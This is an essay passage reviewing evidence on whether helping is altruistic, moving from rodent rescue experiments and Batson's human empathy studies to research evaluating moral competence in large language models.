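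They thought empathy was the likely motive, but their main conclusion was more careful. They wrote that the rats free their cagemates to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". These motives are very different, because if the free rat only wants to stop feeling upset, the trapped rat's escape is a means to that, and the help isn't psychologically altruistic.

### Company as a rival explanation

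The test without contact had a weakness. All nine rats had first spent 12 days in the ordinary arena, where opening the door brought them company. They might have kept opening it because they had learned to expect a chance to play after seeing a trapped cagemate.

Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014), in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats*, compared releases that let the two rats meet with releases that kept them apart. The free rats opened the door more slowly when doing so brought no contact. Later experiments further weakened the empathy account. Rats did not learn to free a companion if, from the start, it could leave only by a rear door. Rats that had already learned to touch the front door kept touching it even when this no longer freed a companion. Trapped rats often went back into the tube once they were used to it, so they may have found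 it less unpleasant than people had assumed.

These results explain how the nine rats could have persisted without caring about their cagemates. They don't show that contact is the only motive, because a rat might want company and also be troubled by its companion's distress.

Sato and colleagues tried to make the distress more obvious by putting one rat in a pool of water and giving another the chance to let it out onto dry ground. The second rat opened the door when the pool was full but not when it was empty. Because the chance of company was the same both times, this looks like good evidence against the contact explanation. However, Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues ran six experiments in which rats chose whom to release. Their rats preferred to release a wet companion over a dry one, but the company of the released rat and being near a pool of water, which the rats apparently liked,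 kept that preference going. Filling the pool had therefore added something the helper may have liked, as well as distressing the soaked rat.

*Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heslin and Brown found that rats stopped helping when they couldn't interact with the freed rat afterwards, whereas Cox and Reichel found that they helped either way. Newen and colleagues doubt that further rat studies will show either full empathy or none, and think that rats have a more limited form of it. That may well be right, but it leaves open which motive makes a rat push the door.

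### Calming the helper

If a rat helps because its companion's distress upsets it, a drug that keeps it calm should stop it from helping. Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues tested this in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), using the anti-anxiety drug midazolam. They compared groups of 16 rats, each with a trapped cagemate. To check that drugged rats could still open the door, they also tested groups of eight with a tube that held chocolate. The table gives the average number of days, out of 12, on which a rat opened the door.

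| Injection | Trapped cagemate | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | Not tested |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Low dose of midazolam | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| High dose of midazolam | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose of midazolam almost never freed their cagemates, but they opened the door for chocolate on five days out of 12, so they evidently weren't too sleepy or clumsy to open it. A fifth group received a drug that blocks the body's stress reactions without entering the brain, and these rats helped about as often as those injected with salt water. Midazolam therefore probably reduced helping by acting on the brain rather than on the rest of the body, such as by slowing the heart.

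The chocolate test is a limited control for sedation because midazolam also increased the rats' interest in chocolate. Undrugged rats opened the door for it on only two of 12 days. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Midazolam can make food taste better, and the injection itself may have made the undrugged rats too nervous to cross the arena alone. In either case, the drugged rats' greater interest in chocolate could have hidden some of the sedation. The low dose, which also calms rats, hardly reduced the number of rescues.

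The experiment suggests that emotion plays a part in the rescues, but it is less helpful in deciding which emotion. The 2016 paper argues that if the rats had only wanted company, they would have opened the door for a cagemate as they did for chocolate. But it mentions that drugs of this type can reduce the action of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, so midazolam may have made the rats less interested in company. The result also fits a wish to relieve their own distress at least as well as it fits concern, because a rat with that motive would stop helping if a drug had already relieved its distress.

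In a further experiment, the researchers measured a stress hormone in 20 rats after each had watched a trapped cagemate for 40 minutes. The rats with the strongest reactions were the slowest to help on later days, although the simplest version of the relief explanation predicts that they would be the quickest. However, a badly frightened rat may just avoid the middle of the arena, much as people at an accident can be too shaken to help. The researchers concluded that moderate stress is best for helping.

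### Trained rats and curious mice

In most of these experiments, the rats had to discover how the door worked, so a rat that never helped may not have known how to open it. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) removed this uncertainty by first training 14 rats to open the door for food. They then tested each rat with food in the tube, with an empty tube and with a cagemate.

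On the first trial with a trapped cagemate, 12 of the 14 rats freed it. Across the trials, the rats opened the door fastest when the tube held food, more slowly for a cagemate and slowest when the tube was empty. The rats were hungry when they opened the door for food, so this result doesn't mean that rats always prefer food to cagemates.

More surprisingly, 10 of the 14 opened the empty tube at least once. On the second day with a cagemate, the difference in opening speed between the occupied and empty tubes was no longer statistically significant. Much of the door-opening was therefore probably a habit left over from training. The cagemate's presence had some further effect, but Blystad and colleagues point out that they hadn't designed the experiment to separate empathy from a wish for contact. They write "door opening" instead of "helping" to avoid prejudging the motive.

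The order of training matters too. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020), rats that had first freed several companions went on to open the box when it was empty. This conflicts with the 2011 finding that rats eventually stop opening an empty tube, although they can take a long time to stop, and a shorter test would miss it.

Mice that free a trapped cagemate may be interested in the tube itself. Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues closed tubes with paper lids that mice could gnaw through (*Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest*, 2019). The mice opened a tube containing a cagemate but not a clear tube containing a ball of yarn. When the researchers covered the yarn tube with white tape, the mice opened it as quickly as they opened the cagemate's tube. After a rescue, a mouse often climbed into the empty tube and stayed there, even when a second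 cagemate was still trapped in another.

Ueno and colleagues conclude that the mice acted out of interest in their companions and in the tube, not empathy. The behaviour with the second cagemate supports this better than the taped tube does, because a mouse chiefly concerned about trapped companions would presumably not settle down in one tube while another companion was stuck nearby. A mouse that couldn't see into the taped tube might have opened it to check whether a companion was inside. The conclusion may not hold for rats, which may help for different reasons.

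None of these experiments gave the free animal an easy way to leave. If a rat is upset by its companion's distress and can't get away, opening the door is the obvious way to end its own distress. So none of the tests described so far rules out relief as the motive for helping.

### Mice that pull an unconscious companion's tongue

In early 2025, several laboratories reported that mice seem to give first aid. Li Zhang's team in California had noticed that when they returned an anaesthetised mouse to its cage, its cagemate sometimes bit around its face. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the resulting study, describes a sequence that starts with sniffing and grooming. If the companion remains unresponsive, the mouse bites its mouth and pulls its tongue outward. It does this more to familiar mice than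 to strangers, and stops when the companion begins to move.

The helped mice woke sooner, and pulling their tongues opened their airways. When the researchers put a plastic ball in an unconscious mouse's mouth, its companion removed it 80 per cent of the time, according to ZME Science, but ignored objects in other parts of the body. None of the mice had met an unconscious mouse before, so they can't have learned the behaviour from its results.

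A team in China found something similar at about the same time. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that ten anaesthetised mice with a companion got back on their feet sooner than nine that were alone. To find out why, the researchers pinched other anaesthetised mice on the paw, back or tongue, and only the tongue pinch woke them faster. They traced a nerve pathway from the tongue to a part of the brainstem that controls wakefulness. When they blocked this pathway, a companion pulling the tongue no longer sped recovery.

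The unconscious mouse therefore does benefit, and researchers know quite a lot about how, which makes this a good example of help in the functional sense. It doesn't follow that the other mouse pulls the tongue *in order to* wake its companion. Peggy Mason, who co-wrote the original rat study, made this point in Michigan Public's *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (2025). She remarked that if she drops $20 in the street and somebody picks it up, that person has been helped, but she hasn't helped them. Mason thinks the mice are investigating something odd.

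Zhang's team tried to rule out curiosity by repeating the test on five days. A curious mouse should lose interest as the novelty wears off, but the behaviour increased slightly. Mason replied that mice might need longer than five days to get bored. The 2011 rat study used a similar argument, but with about a month of testing.

Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, proposes a more specific alternative, that a companion's unusual position may draw mice to its face. The unconscious and dead mice, which got a strong response, lay on their backs, while the "sleeping" mice, which got little attention, lay on their bellies. Mice rarely lie on their backs when they rest or meet other mice. They often groom each other's faces, and a mouse that grooms an open mouth and meets no resistance could end up pulling the tongue and removing any object stuck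 inside. Arakawa adds that mice sometimes eat each other, and that anyone who attributes a wish to rescue to them should consider whether to attribute a wish to murder to them too.

The objection is strong because the sleeping and unconscious mice differed in posture as well as responsiveness. It also explains why the helpers stop when the companion wakes up, since a waking mouse turns over. Laying some unconscious mice on their bellies with their mouths closed would test the objection. If their companions still turned them over and pulled their tongues, posture alone would not explain the behaviour.

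Some of the other evidence is harder for Arakawa to explain. Cao's team found that the helpers' jaw muscles worked much harder during tongue-pulling than during grooming, which is evidence that tongue-pulling isn't just grooming in an unusual place. But a tongue may be harder to pull than fur, and muscle activity isn't a measure of what the mouse is trying to achieve. Cao's team also found that mice ignored dead companions, whereas Sun's mice tried to "revive" them. Posture alone can't explain this disagreement unless the two teams laid out the bodies differently. The teams also disagree about familiarity, since in Cao's experiments only females did less for strangers.

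*A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, by Sun, Wu and Hong in the same issue of *Science*, found a brain region that registers whether another mouse is unresponsive and drives the grooming of its head. Zhang's team found that oxytocin was necessary for the reviving behaviour. Both findings make it less likely that the mice would treat any strange object in the same way. Still, knowing which cells are active when a mouse pulls another mouse's tongue doesn't tell us what the first mouse wants. James Burkett, a neuroscientist who thinks an "altruistic impulse" drives the behaviour, accepts that nobody can infer an intention to help from these observations.

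The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) describes another mouse study in which the animals may have helped to relieve their own distress. The observers showed signs of stress near an anaesthetised companion. Grooming and licking the companion helped it recover and reduced the observers' stress. A mouse could find its companion's stillness unpleasant and do whatever ends it.

An innate behaviour can have a caring motive, as Sober argued about parents, although some reports contrast instinct with intention. A better test would make tongue-pulling useless and give the mouse another way to wake its companion, such as a lever. A mouse that learned to press the lever would be doing more than following a fixed routine, though it might still be acting for its own comfort.

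### Elaine and the electric shocks

In experiments on people, researchers can make it easy for participants to leave. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues did this in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Forty-four women each watched what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, who was actually an actress on a recording. Elaine was supposed to complete up to ten trials of a task while receiving electric shocks at random. She appeared to be in pain, and explained that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

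Half of the women knew that they would have to watch only the first two trials, so if they refused to help, they could go home and see no more of Elaine's suffering. The others knew they would have to watch all the trials. Batson also varied how much empathy the women felt by telling some that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own and others that they were very different, because people usually feel more for those who resemble them. Each of the four groups had 11 women.

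| Elaine's interests | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the participant's | 2 of 11 took her place | 7 of 11 |
| Similar to the participant's | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

A woman who only wants to stop feeling upset, like the relief-seeking robot beside the open door, should help mainly when she would otherwise have to keep watching. The women who thought Elaine was unlike them did this. Those who thought she was like them helped nearly as often when they could leave as when they had to keep watching, or slightly more often.

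Similarity might have changed something other than empathy, so Batson's team ran a second experiment with 48 women. All of them took a harmless pill, which some expected to make them feel warm and sensitive and others expected to make them uneasy. The team expected that a woman who attributed her warm feelings to the pill would see her reaction to Elaine as mainly distress, and that a woman who attributed her unease to the pill would see it as mainly empathy. Of the women led to see their reaction as distress, a third helped when leaving was easy and three quarters when it was hard. Of those led to see it as empathy, 83 per cent helped when leaving was easy and 58 per cent when it was hard.

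The groups were small, and the second experiment depends on a fairly fragile chain of assumptions about how people interpret their feelings. But the pattern is hard to explain if everyone only wanted to get away from an unpleasant sight. Batson took it as support for his empathy–altruism hypothesis, which holds that feeling empathy for someone in need produces a desire for their welfare as an end in itself.

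An egoist can reply that the women who felt empathy may have helped Elaine because they expected to be troubled by thoughts of her after leaving the laboratory. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that a memory procedure would soon make them forget the person in need. Among these participants, those who felt empathy still helped.

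### Guilt, pride and sadness

After relief from distress, critics suggested other selfish motives for helping, such as avoiding guilt. In one of five studies that Batson's group published in 1988, participants heard about Katie Banks, a student who was struggling to support her younger siblings after their parents had died. Before deciding whether to volunteer their time to help her, they saw a form on which either most or few of the previous participants had volunteered. People find it easier to excuse themselves from helping when others have refused. Participants who felt little empathy did volunteer less when few others had, but those who felt a lot of empathy volunteered at a high rate in both conditions.

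In another of the 1988 studies, participants who felt empathy were just as pleased when the person in need escaped the shocks without their help as when they helped. If they had wanted to help because they looked forward to feeling proud of themselves, they should have been disappointed when the problem was solved without them.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested instead that empathy makes people sad, and that they help because they have learned that helping cheers them up. In 1987, they gave participants a pill and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Those who felt empathy then helped no more than the others, as the sadness explanation predicts. Batson's group replied in 1989 with an experiment in which participants expected to watch something that would cheer them up anyway. These participants didn't need to help in order to feel better, but those who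 felt empathy still helped.

The two results conflict, and it isn't obvious which manipulation worked as intended. Participants told that a drug had frozen their mood might have been distracted by the thought or believed that their feelings for the victim were not really their own. Participants who expected a pleasant film might have wanted to feel better sooner.

In 1997, Cialdini proposed that people who feel empathy see the other person as partly themselves. In his data, this sense of "oneness" explained helping better than empathic concern did. This probably wouldn't make the help selfish. A woman who says her sister's troubles are her own doesn't usually mean that she cares only because she thinks they are the same person.

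Many of these experiments had small samples and manipulated empathy by asking some participants to imagine how the other person felt and others to remain objective. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues repeated a typical version online with a much larger sample and a preregistered plan. Asking people to remain objective reduced their empathic concern, but asking them to imagine the other's feelings didn't clearly increase it. So the classic experiments may have compared people in their normal state with people who were holding back their feelings, without raising anyone's empathy. People who felt more empathic concern still wrote more supportive messages to the person in need, and neither distress nor oneness accounted for this.

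Even if Batson is right about altruism, an altruistic motive isn't necessarily a moral one. In a 1995 experiment by his group, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a waiting list for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. The researchers asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. A third of the first group moved her ahead, compared with nearly three quarters of the second. Many in the second group apparently wanted to help Sheri for her own sake, and so treated the other children unfairly.

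### Flipping a coin to look fair

Batson studied fairness by putting people in a situation where they knew what was fair and could profit by ignoring it. In a series of studies that began in 1997 with *In a Very Different Voice*, he asked each participant to assign two tasks, one to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The stranger would believe that the tasks had been assigned by chance. In some of the studies, the instructions mentioned that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the raffle task, for example by flipping a coin, and the experimenter left a coin on the table.

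About half of the participants flipped the coin, which they did in private. In the first study with a coin, nine of the ten who flipped it gave themselves the better task. If all ten had obeyed the coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. In later versions, between 85 and 90 per cent of those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task, about the same as those who didn't flip it.

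An observer who recorded only whether people used a fair procedure would have counted half of the participants as fair. Many of them also rated their own decision as more moral than the other participants rated theirs. Batson calls this moral hypocrisy, meaning the desire to appear moral, to oneself or others, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires.

Some of them may have intended to obey the coin but given in when it assigned them the worse task. The result alone doesn't distinguish this failure of will from hypocrisy. Participants could also have flipped again, or decided after the coin landed that heads gave them the better task. Batson's group therefore labelled the coin in a 1999 follow-up, but most people who flipped it still got the better task. They then sat some participants in front of a mirror, which makes people more aware of how their conduct compares with their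 standards. Of those who flipped the coin there, half got the better task, as expected from a fair coin.

The mirror made the participants behave fairly without giving them any new information about the stranger. So they could already apply the standard, and the mirror probably made their own cheating harder to ignore. An honest shopkeeper might also find it easier to stay honest in front of a mirror, but someone moved only by fairness to the stranger wouldn't need a mirror to act fairly.

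### Choosing not to know

Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has to accept the result. Many dictators give something away, perhaps because they care about the recipient or about fairness. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested that explanation in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007).

In the basic game, the dictator chose between option A, which paid $6 to the dictator and $1 to the recipient, and option B, which paid $5 to each. Of 19 dictators, 14 chose B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more.

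In the second game, the dictators still received $6 for A and $5 for B, but they didn't know what the recipient would get. The recipient's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that A paid the recipient $5 and B paid $1. If they were swapped, A was better for both the dictator and the recipient. The dictators could find out which payments applied by clicking a button, which cost nothing.

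A dictator who wants the recipient to do well has a good reason to click, because otherwise she can't tell which option is kinder. Yet 14 of 32 didn't click, and most of these took the $6. Sixteen of the dictators had the same payments as in the basic game, and any of them could have found this out with a click. Only six of them (38 per cent) chose the fair option, compared with 74 per cent in the basic game.

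So at least some of the people who were fair in the basic game probably weren't motivated by wanting a fair result. They may have wanted to avoid knowingly doing something unfair, or to avoid thinking of themselves as selfish. Either motive makes people fair when they can see the consequences and leaves them free to be selfish when they can't. The experiment also contains evidence that some people do want a fair result, since 18 dictators did click.

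People are more likely to stay ignorant when they can do so by doing nothing. In Dana's game, a dictator who did nothing remained ignorant. Zachary Grossman (2014) varied this in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*. When dictators had to click to learn the payments, 45 per cent stayed ignorant. The figure was 25 per cent when they had to click one button or the other, and only 3 per cent when they had to click to *avoid* learning. Some of those who stayed ignorant in the first case may not have thought the button worth the trouble.

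Christine Exley and Judd Kessler looked for that sort of explanation in an experiment with 4,626 participants. They found that some people did avoid information in order to look good to themselves or others, but this motive played a much smaller part than researchers usually assume. Inattention and confusion can produce the same behaviour.

The basic effect has nonetheless held up. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined results from 6,531 participants. When people could choose whether to learn how their decisions would affect others, 40 per cent on average chose not to, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. The original experiment, which had few participants, found a drop of 36 points, more than twice as large. People who chose to find out were also more generous than people who were simply told,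 as one would expect if those who care most about others are the ones who choose to find out.

### Rival motives that remain

Batson's critics kept proposing new selfish motives. Sober and Wilson, who defend psychological altruism on other grounds, argued in *Unto Others* that his experiments couldn't refute egoism, because an egoist could always suggest a subtler reward. Someone who helps because she expects God to reward real concern for others, like the God-fearing shopkeeper, could pass every test Batson devised.

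An egoist doesn't need to find one selfish motive that explains every result, because each experiment removes one selfish reason for helping and leaves the others available. A person might pass the escape test by helping Elaine in order to avoid guilt, then pass the guilt test by helping Katie Banks in order to feel better, without being altruistic in either. To exclude this, an experimenter would have to block all the suspected motives at once, which would be hard to do without the participants noticing something strange.

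The experiments did weaken the case for egoism. Before 1981, someone could reasonably have believed that people help the suffering only so that they don't have to watch. That view predicted who would leave, and the prediction failed. An egoist can still appeal to several motives, each taking over whenever a test blocks another, but this theory is less plausible than the one Batson first tested. The egoist now has to explain why the right selfish motive is always available to people who feel empathy and so often absent in people who don't. Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder, who reviewed the evidence in 2010, thought that Batson had made real progress without settling the matter, which seems fair.

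Experiments have ruled out fewer possible motives for helping in rodents than in people. Researchers can't ask a mouse what it expected, or mislead it about how soon it will forget its companion. But they can control nearly everything a mouse has ever experienced, and they can intervene in ways that would be unethical with human participants, such as switching particular brain cells on and off. This should eventually make it possible to separate concern for a companion from the wish for relief, if researchers can soothe a rodent's own distress without also making it indifferent to its companion's, which midazolam evidently wasn't precise enough to do.

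All of these experiments also compare groups. Ten of the 11 women who thought Elaine was like them took her place when they could easily have left, compared with two of the 11 who thought she was different. The difference is good evidence that empathy moved some of the ten to help when they would not have done so just to feel better, but we can't tell from it which ones. One may have wanted to impress the experimenter, and another may have been the sort of person who volunteers for everything. To find out whether she was, someone would have to observe what she did on other days.

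## Whether language models act on moral considerations

Batson could ask each woman only once whether she would take Elaine's place. Researchers can put a language model in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail at a time and, if they have access to its internals, alter those too. This should make a language model easier to study than a person. But a language model has learned from a vast amount of moral argument, so it may answer a moral question well just because its training data contained many good answers to it.

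Julia Haas and ten co-authors, from Google DeepMind and several universities, addressed this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). The paper distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. The self-driving bus illustrated the difference, since it could brake for a pedestrian whether or not morally relevant considerations made it do so. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that a system can perform well without understanding.

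*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms to Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Linguists usually worry that performance makes people look less competent than they are, since a tired speaker may stumble over a sentence whose grammar she knows. The worry about language models is that good performance makes them look more morally competent than they are.

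May thinks this matters for decisions such as who should receive a donated organ. Nobody can test a model on every patient in advance, and Haas and her co-authors expect competence to be the best evidence that it will keep performing well. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. He also thinks researchers need tests that could detect it.

### Three difficulties

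Haas and her co-authors call the first difficulty the facsimile problem. A model could give the same answer to a moral problem by reasoning about it or by reproducing patterns of reasoning from its training data. In a well-known case from moral psychology, Heinz's dying wife needs a drug that he can't afford. A model that gives a thoughtful answer about whether Heinz should steal the drug was probably trained on many discussions of the case.

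Another difficulty is that many considerations can bear on the same case and affect one another. It is usually wrong to lie to your wife, but not if you are hiding the preparations for her surprise party. A model therefore has to work out which facts matter in each case, and how much, rather than rely on a list of wrong actions.

The last difficulty is pluralism, which commentators on the paper explain in different ways. May says that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so a test designed in one country might mark a reasonable answer from another as wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a problem within the model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. A model may argue well as a utilitarian today and as a Kantian tomorrow, but we could infer little from either answer about how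 it would act.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' judgements of real dilemmas with people's, and finds that they match when most people agree with one another. When people are divided, the models rely on a narrower set of values than people do, which a test with only easy cases would miss.

### Changing one feature at a time

Haas and her co-authors recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases, such as a puzzle they devised about artificial insemination within a family. They also recommend changing both morally relevant and morally irrelevant features of each case to see which changes affect the answer.

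Suppose Tom tells his wife on Monday that he has to work late, but he is at a casino, gambling with their savings. A researcher asks three models how wrong the lie is, from 0 to 10. She then changes the reason for the lie, so that Tom is preparing a surprise party for his wife. Finally, she goes back to the casino version and changes Monday to Tuesday. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Casino, Monday | Surprise party, Monday | Casino, Tuesday |
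|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 4 |

All three models give the same answer to the original question. Model B seems to condemn lies whatever their purpose. Model C takes Tom's reason into account, but it is also more lenient on Tuesdays, so something morally irrelevant affects its judgement too. Only model A changes its answer exactly when it should. Mao and colleagues' test of motivation has a similar structure, since it requires an agent to persist when morality is at stake and adapt when it isn't.

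Model A could still have learned that people write approvingly of surprise parties. To check this, the researcher could add that surprises give Tom's wife panic attacks and that he has promised never to plan one. This keeps the phrase "surprise party" but makes the lie much harder to excuse. If the model's rating rises, the phrase alone doesn't explain its answers. No single pair of cases rules out every shortcut, but each new pair makes it harder to find one that explains all the results.

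Models have often changed their answers for irrelevant reasons. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that earlier models sometimes changed their moral judgements when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Haas and colleagues cite an experiment where models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to write a brief reply or choose from a list. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that incidental emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

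These results are evidence against the models' competence, but people are also inconsistent. A juror who is harsher before lunch may still care about justice. Such mistakes show that something irrelevant influenced the judgement, but relevant considerations may have influenced it too.

Someone also has to decide which features are morally relevant, and moral pluralism makes this hard. In one case researchers have used to test models, Julian's grandmother serves him grilled octopus at her eightieth birthday dinner, a week after he finished a book about how intelligent octopuses are. If a model's answer leaves out the octopus's intelligence, the model may have missed a relevant feature, or the answer may be consistent with the moral outlook of many people at the dinner.

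*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) suggests avoiding this problem by measuring competence through structural conditions instead of comparing models with people, so researchers needn't first agree on the right answers. But structure alone can't show that a model's considerations are moral, because a consistent miser could also have well-organised values.

### What 69 studies measured

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. The number of such papers doubled about every 14 months. Researchers asked models for verdicts in all but one of the 69, and in 52 they compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid online workers. *Beyond Verdicts* objects that there is often no single answer to match, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated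 moral questions. It favours testing whether a model's verdicts stay within reasonable limits, which only ten of the papers did.

Almost all the studies also described their cases so that it was clear what mattered. A typical test case leaves out irrelevant details, uses words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends by asking what somebody should do. Snoswell and his co-authors think that researchers who write such a case have already done "99% of the work on behalf of the model". They judge that only one study gave models a stream of events and left them to pick out the moral features. Only three tested whether models could tell when they needed more information.

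Models had to justify their verdicts in 33 of the 69 papers, but none of the papers investigated whether the justifications were related to how the models reached those verdicts. This is the most serious gap for judging competence, because a shopkeeper who charges fair prices out of prudence could justify them as well as one who does so out of honesty.

Some evidence suggests that a model's justification can differ from what produced its verdict. MINT Lab's overview *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 experiment by Samway and colleagues with more than 50 models and 640 versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway vehicle so that it kills fewer people. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. The later explanations may therefore be poor reports of what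 produced the answers, although a model might also decide differently when it reasons first.

### Cases that do not point out what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether tidy cases make models look better than they are. They gave six models and a group of ordinary people the same cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features, say how important each is, explain why it matters, decide what to do, and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

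The first experiment used 12 published cases, including the Heinz dilemma. In another case, a technology reviewer with many followers finds that a product is "potentially harmful to users" and has to decide whether to say so. That wording already states the main moral consideration.

The second experiment used 12 new cases with less helpful wording. In one, Ethan, who volunteers for a cat rescue, visits a family that wants to adopt a cat. The day is warm and it has recently rained. The three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Boxes and bags cover the floors, and he can hear a train and some dogs. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat. He also describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what else he should do. A careful reader may wonder whether the parents are neglecting the children or are simply poor,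 but the story mentions neither possibility.

Kilov and colleagues analysed the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score *β* relative to the human answers. The probability that an assessor prefers the system's answer to the human one is then

1 / (1 + *e*^−*β*)

A score of 0 means an even chance. GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying morally relevant features in the published cases, which corresponds to a probability of 58 per cent. The table gives this probability for each model whose score differed significantly from the human baseline.

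| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four of the six models did better than people on the published cases. On the new cases, none did better and three did worse. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighing features in the new cases. The models' weakness was in noticing which features mattered and judging how much, and none was significantly worse than people at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

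This result is useful, but the differences are modest. The new cases were unfamiliar, used less moral language and contained more irrelevant detail, so we can't tell how much of the decline is due to the facsimile problem and how much to the missing hints or the extra detail.

The comparison was also harder on the models than it looks, because Kilov and colleagues used only the best of several human answers to each case. The assessors may not have been very discerning, either. In the second experiment they rated answers from professional moral philosophers no higher than those from ordinary people. Perhaps philosophers are no better at such cases, or perhaps the assessors couldn't see the difference. More capable models have since replaced all six, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use now, though the lesson about how to design a test still holds.

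### Two verdicts from the same data

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how models reason about dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote a marking scheme for each of its 1,000 cases. Each scheme has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018, and each criterion is weighted by importance. A criterion might require the answer to mention a particular person's interests. Criteria that describe faults, such as recommending something illegal, have negative weights. Another language model then judges which criteria each answer meets.

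The first results were discouraging. The reasoning that models produced before answering usually met the researchers' criteria for avoiding harm, but it met fewer than half of the criteria for logical process, which require a model to explain how different considerations bear on one another. The paper's text gives averages of 77.5 and 41.5 per cent, although the scores it lists for the 14 models average 81.1 and 47.9 per cent. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same company, and performance in mathematics or coding did not predict performance on this test.

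Some of this may be because companies such as OpenAI and Google usually release only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see all of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored lowest on logical process, at 26.9 per cent, might have reasoned better than its summary suggests.

Menghang Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reached a much more favourable verdict from the same data. Lazar had also co-written the survey and the experiments with cluttered cases. They noticed that the philosophers had listed everything a good answer might consider, whereas the models had answered the question. A sensible answer doesn't mention every consideration, so leaving some out isn't a sign of incompetence.

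Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes themselves. In a sample of 100 cases, the schemes by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' schemes, by weight. The models' ordinary answers to the same cases scored only about 70. The models also added many points the philosophers had not included. Most of these were about how to reason or give advice, such as separating facts from assumptions, and it is debatable whether they count as moral considerations.

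The philosophers had also not followed their instructions, which were to write criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar judged 44 per cent of the criteria too specific. Some combined several requirements, so an answer could make the main point and still fail. After Zhu and Lazar had these criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The original study gives another reason to doubt that 70 is a poor score. To check their marking schemes, the researchers asked experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 cases, about 500 words each. These averaged between 0.53 and 0.55, where a perfect score is 1. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so the experts' scores can't be compared fairly with the models', but they do suggest that the original criteria were very demanding.

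The new verdict has weaknesses too. The two language models that rewrote the test come from families it was supposed to evaluate. More importantly, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points when it wrote marking schemes. On the rewritten test, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. If a task hardly distinguishes the weakest models from the strongest, it may mainly require them to recall what people usually say about a given kind of dilemma, as the facsimile problem would lead us to expect.

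The reanalysis shows that the low scores were weak evidence of a moral blind spot, because models can list most of the relevant considerations when asked. Zhu and Lazar accept that this doesn't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons, and that the same models might do worse in messier situations, where nobody has told them there is a moral question to answer.

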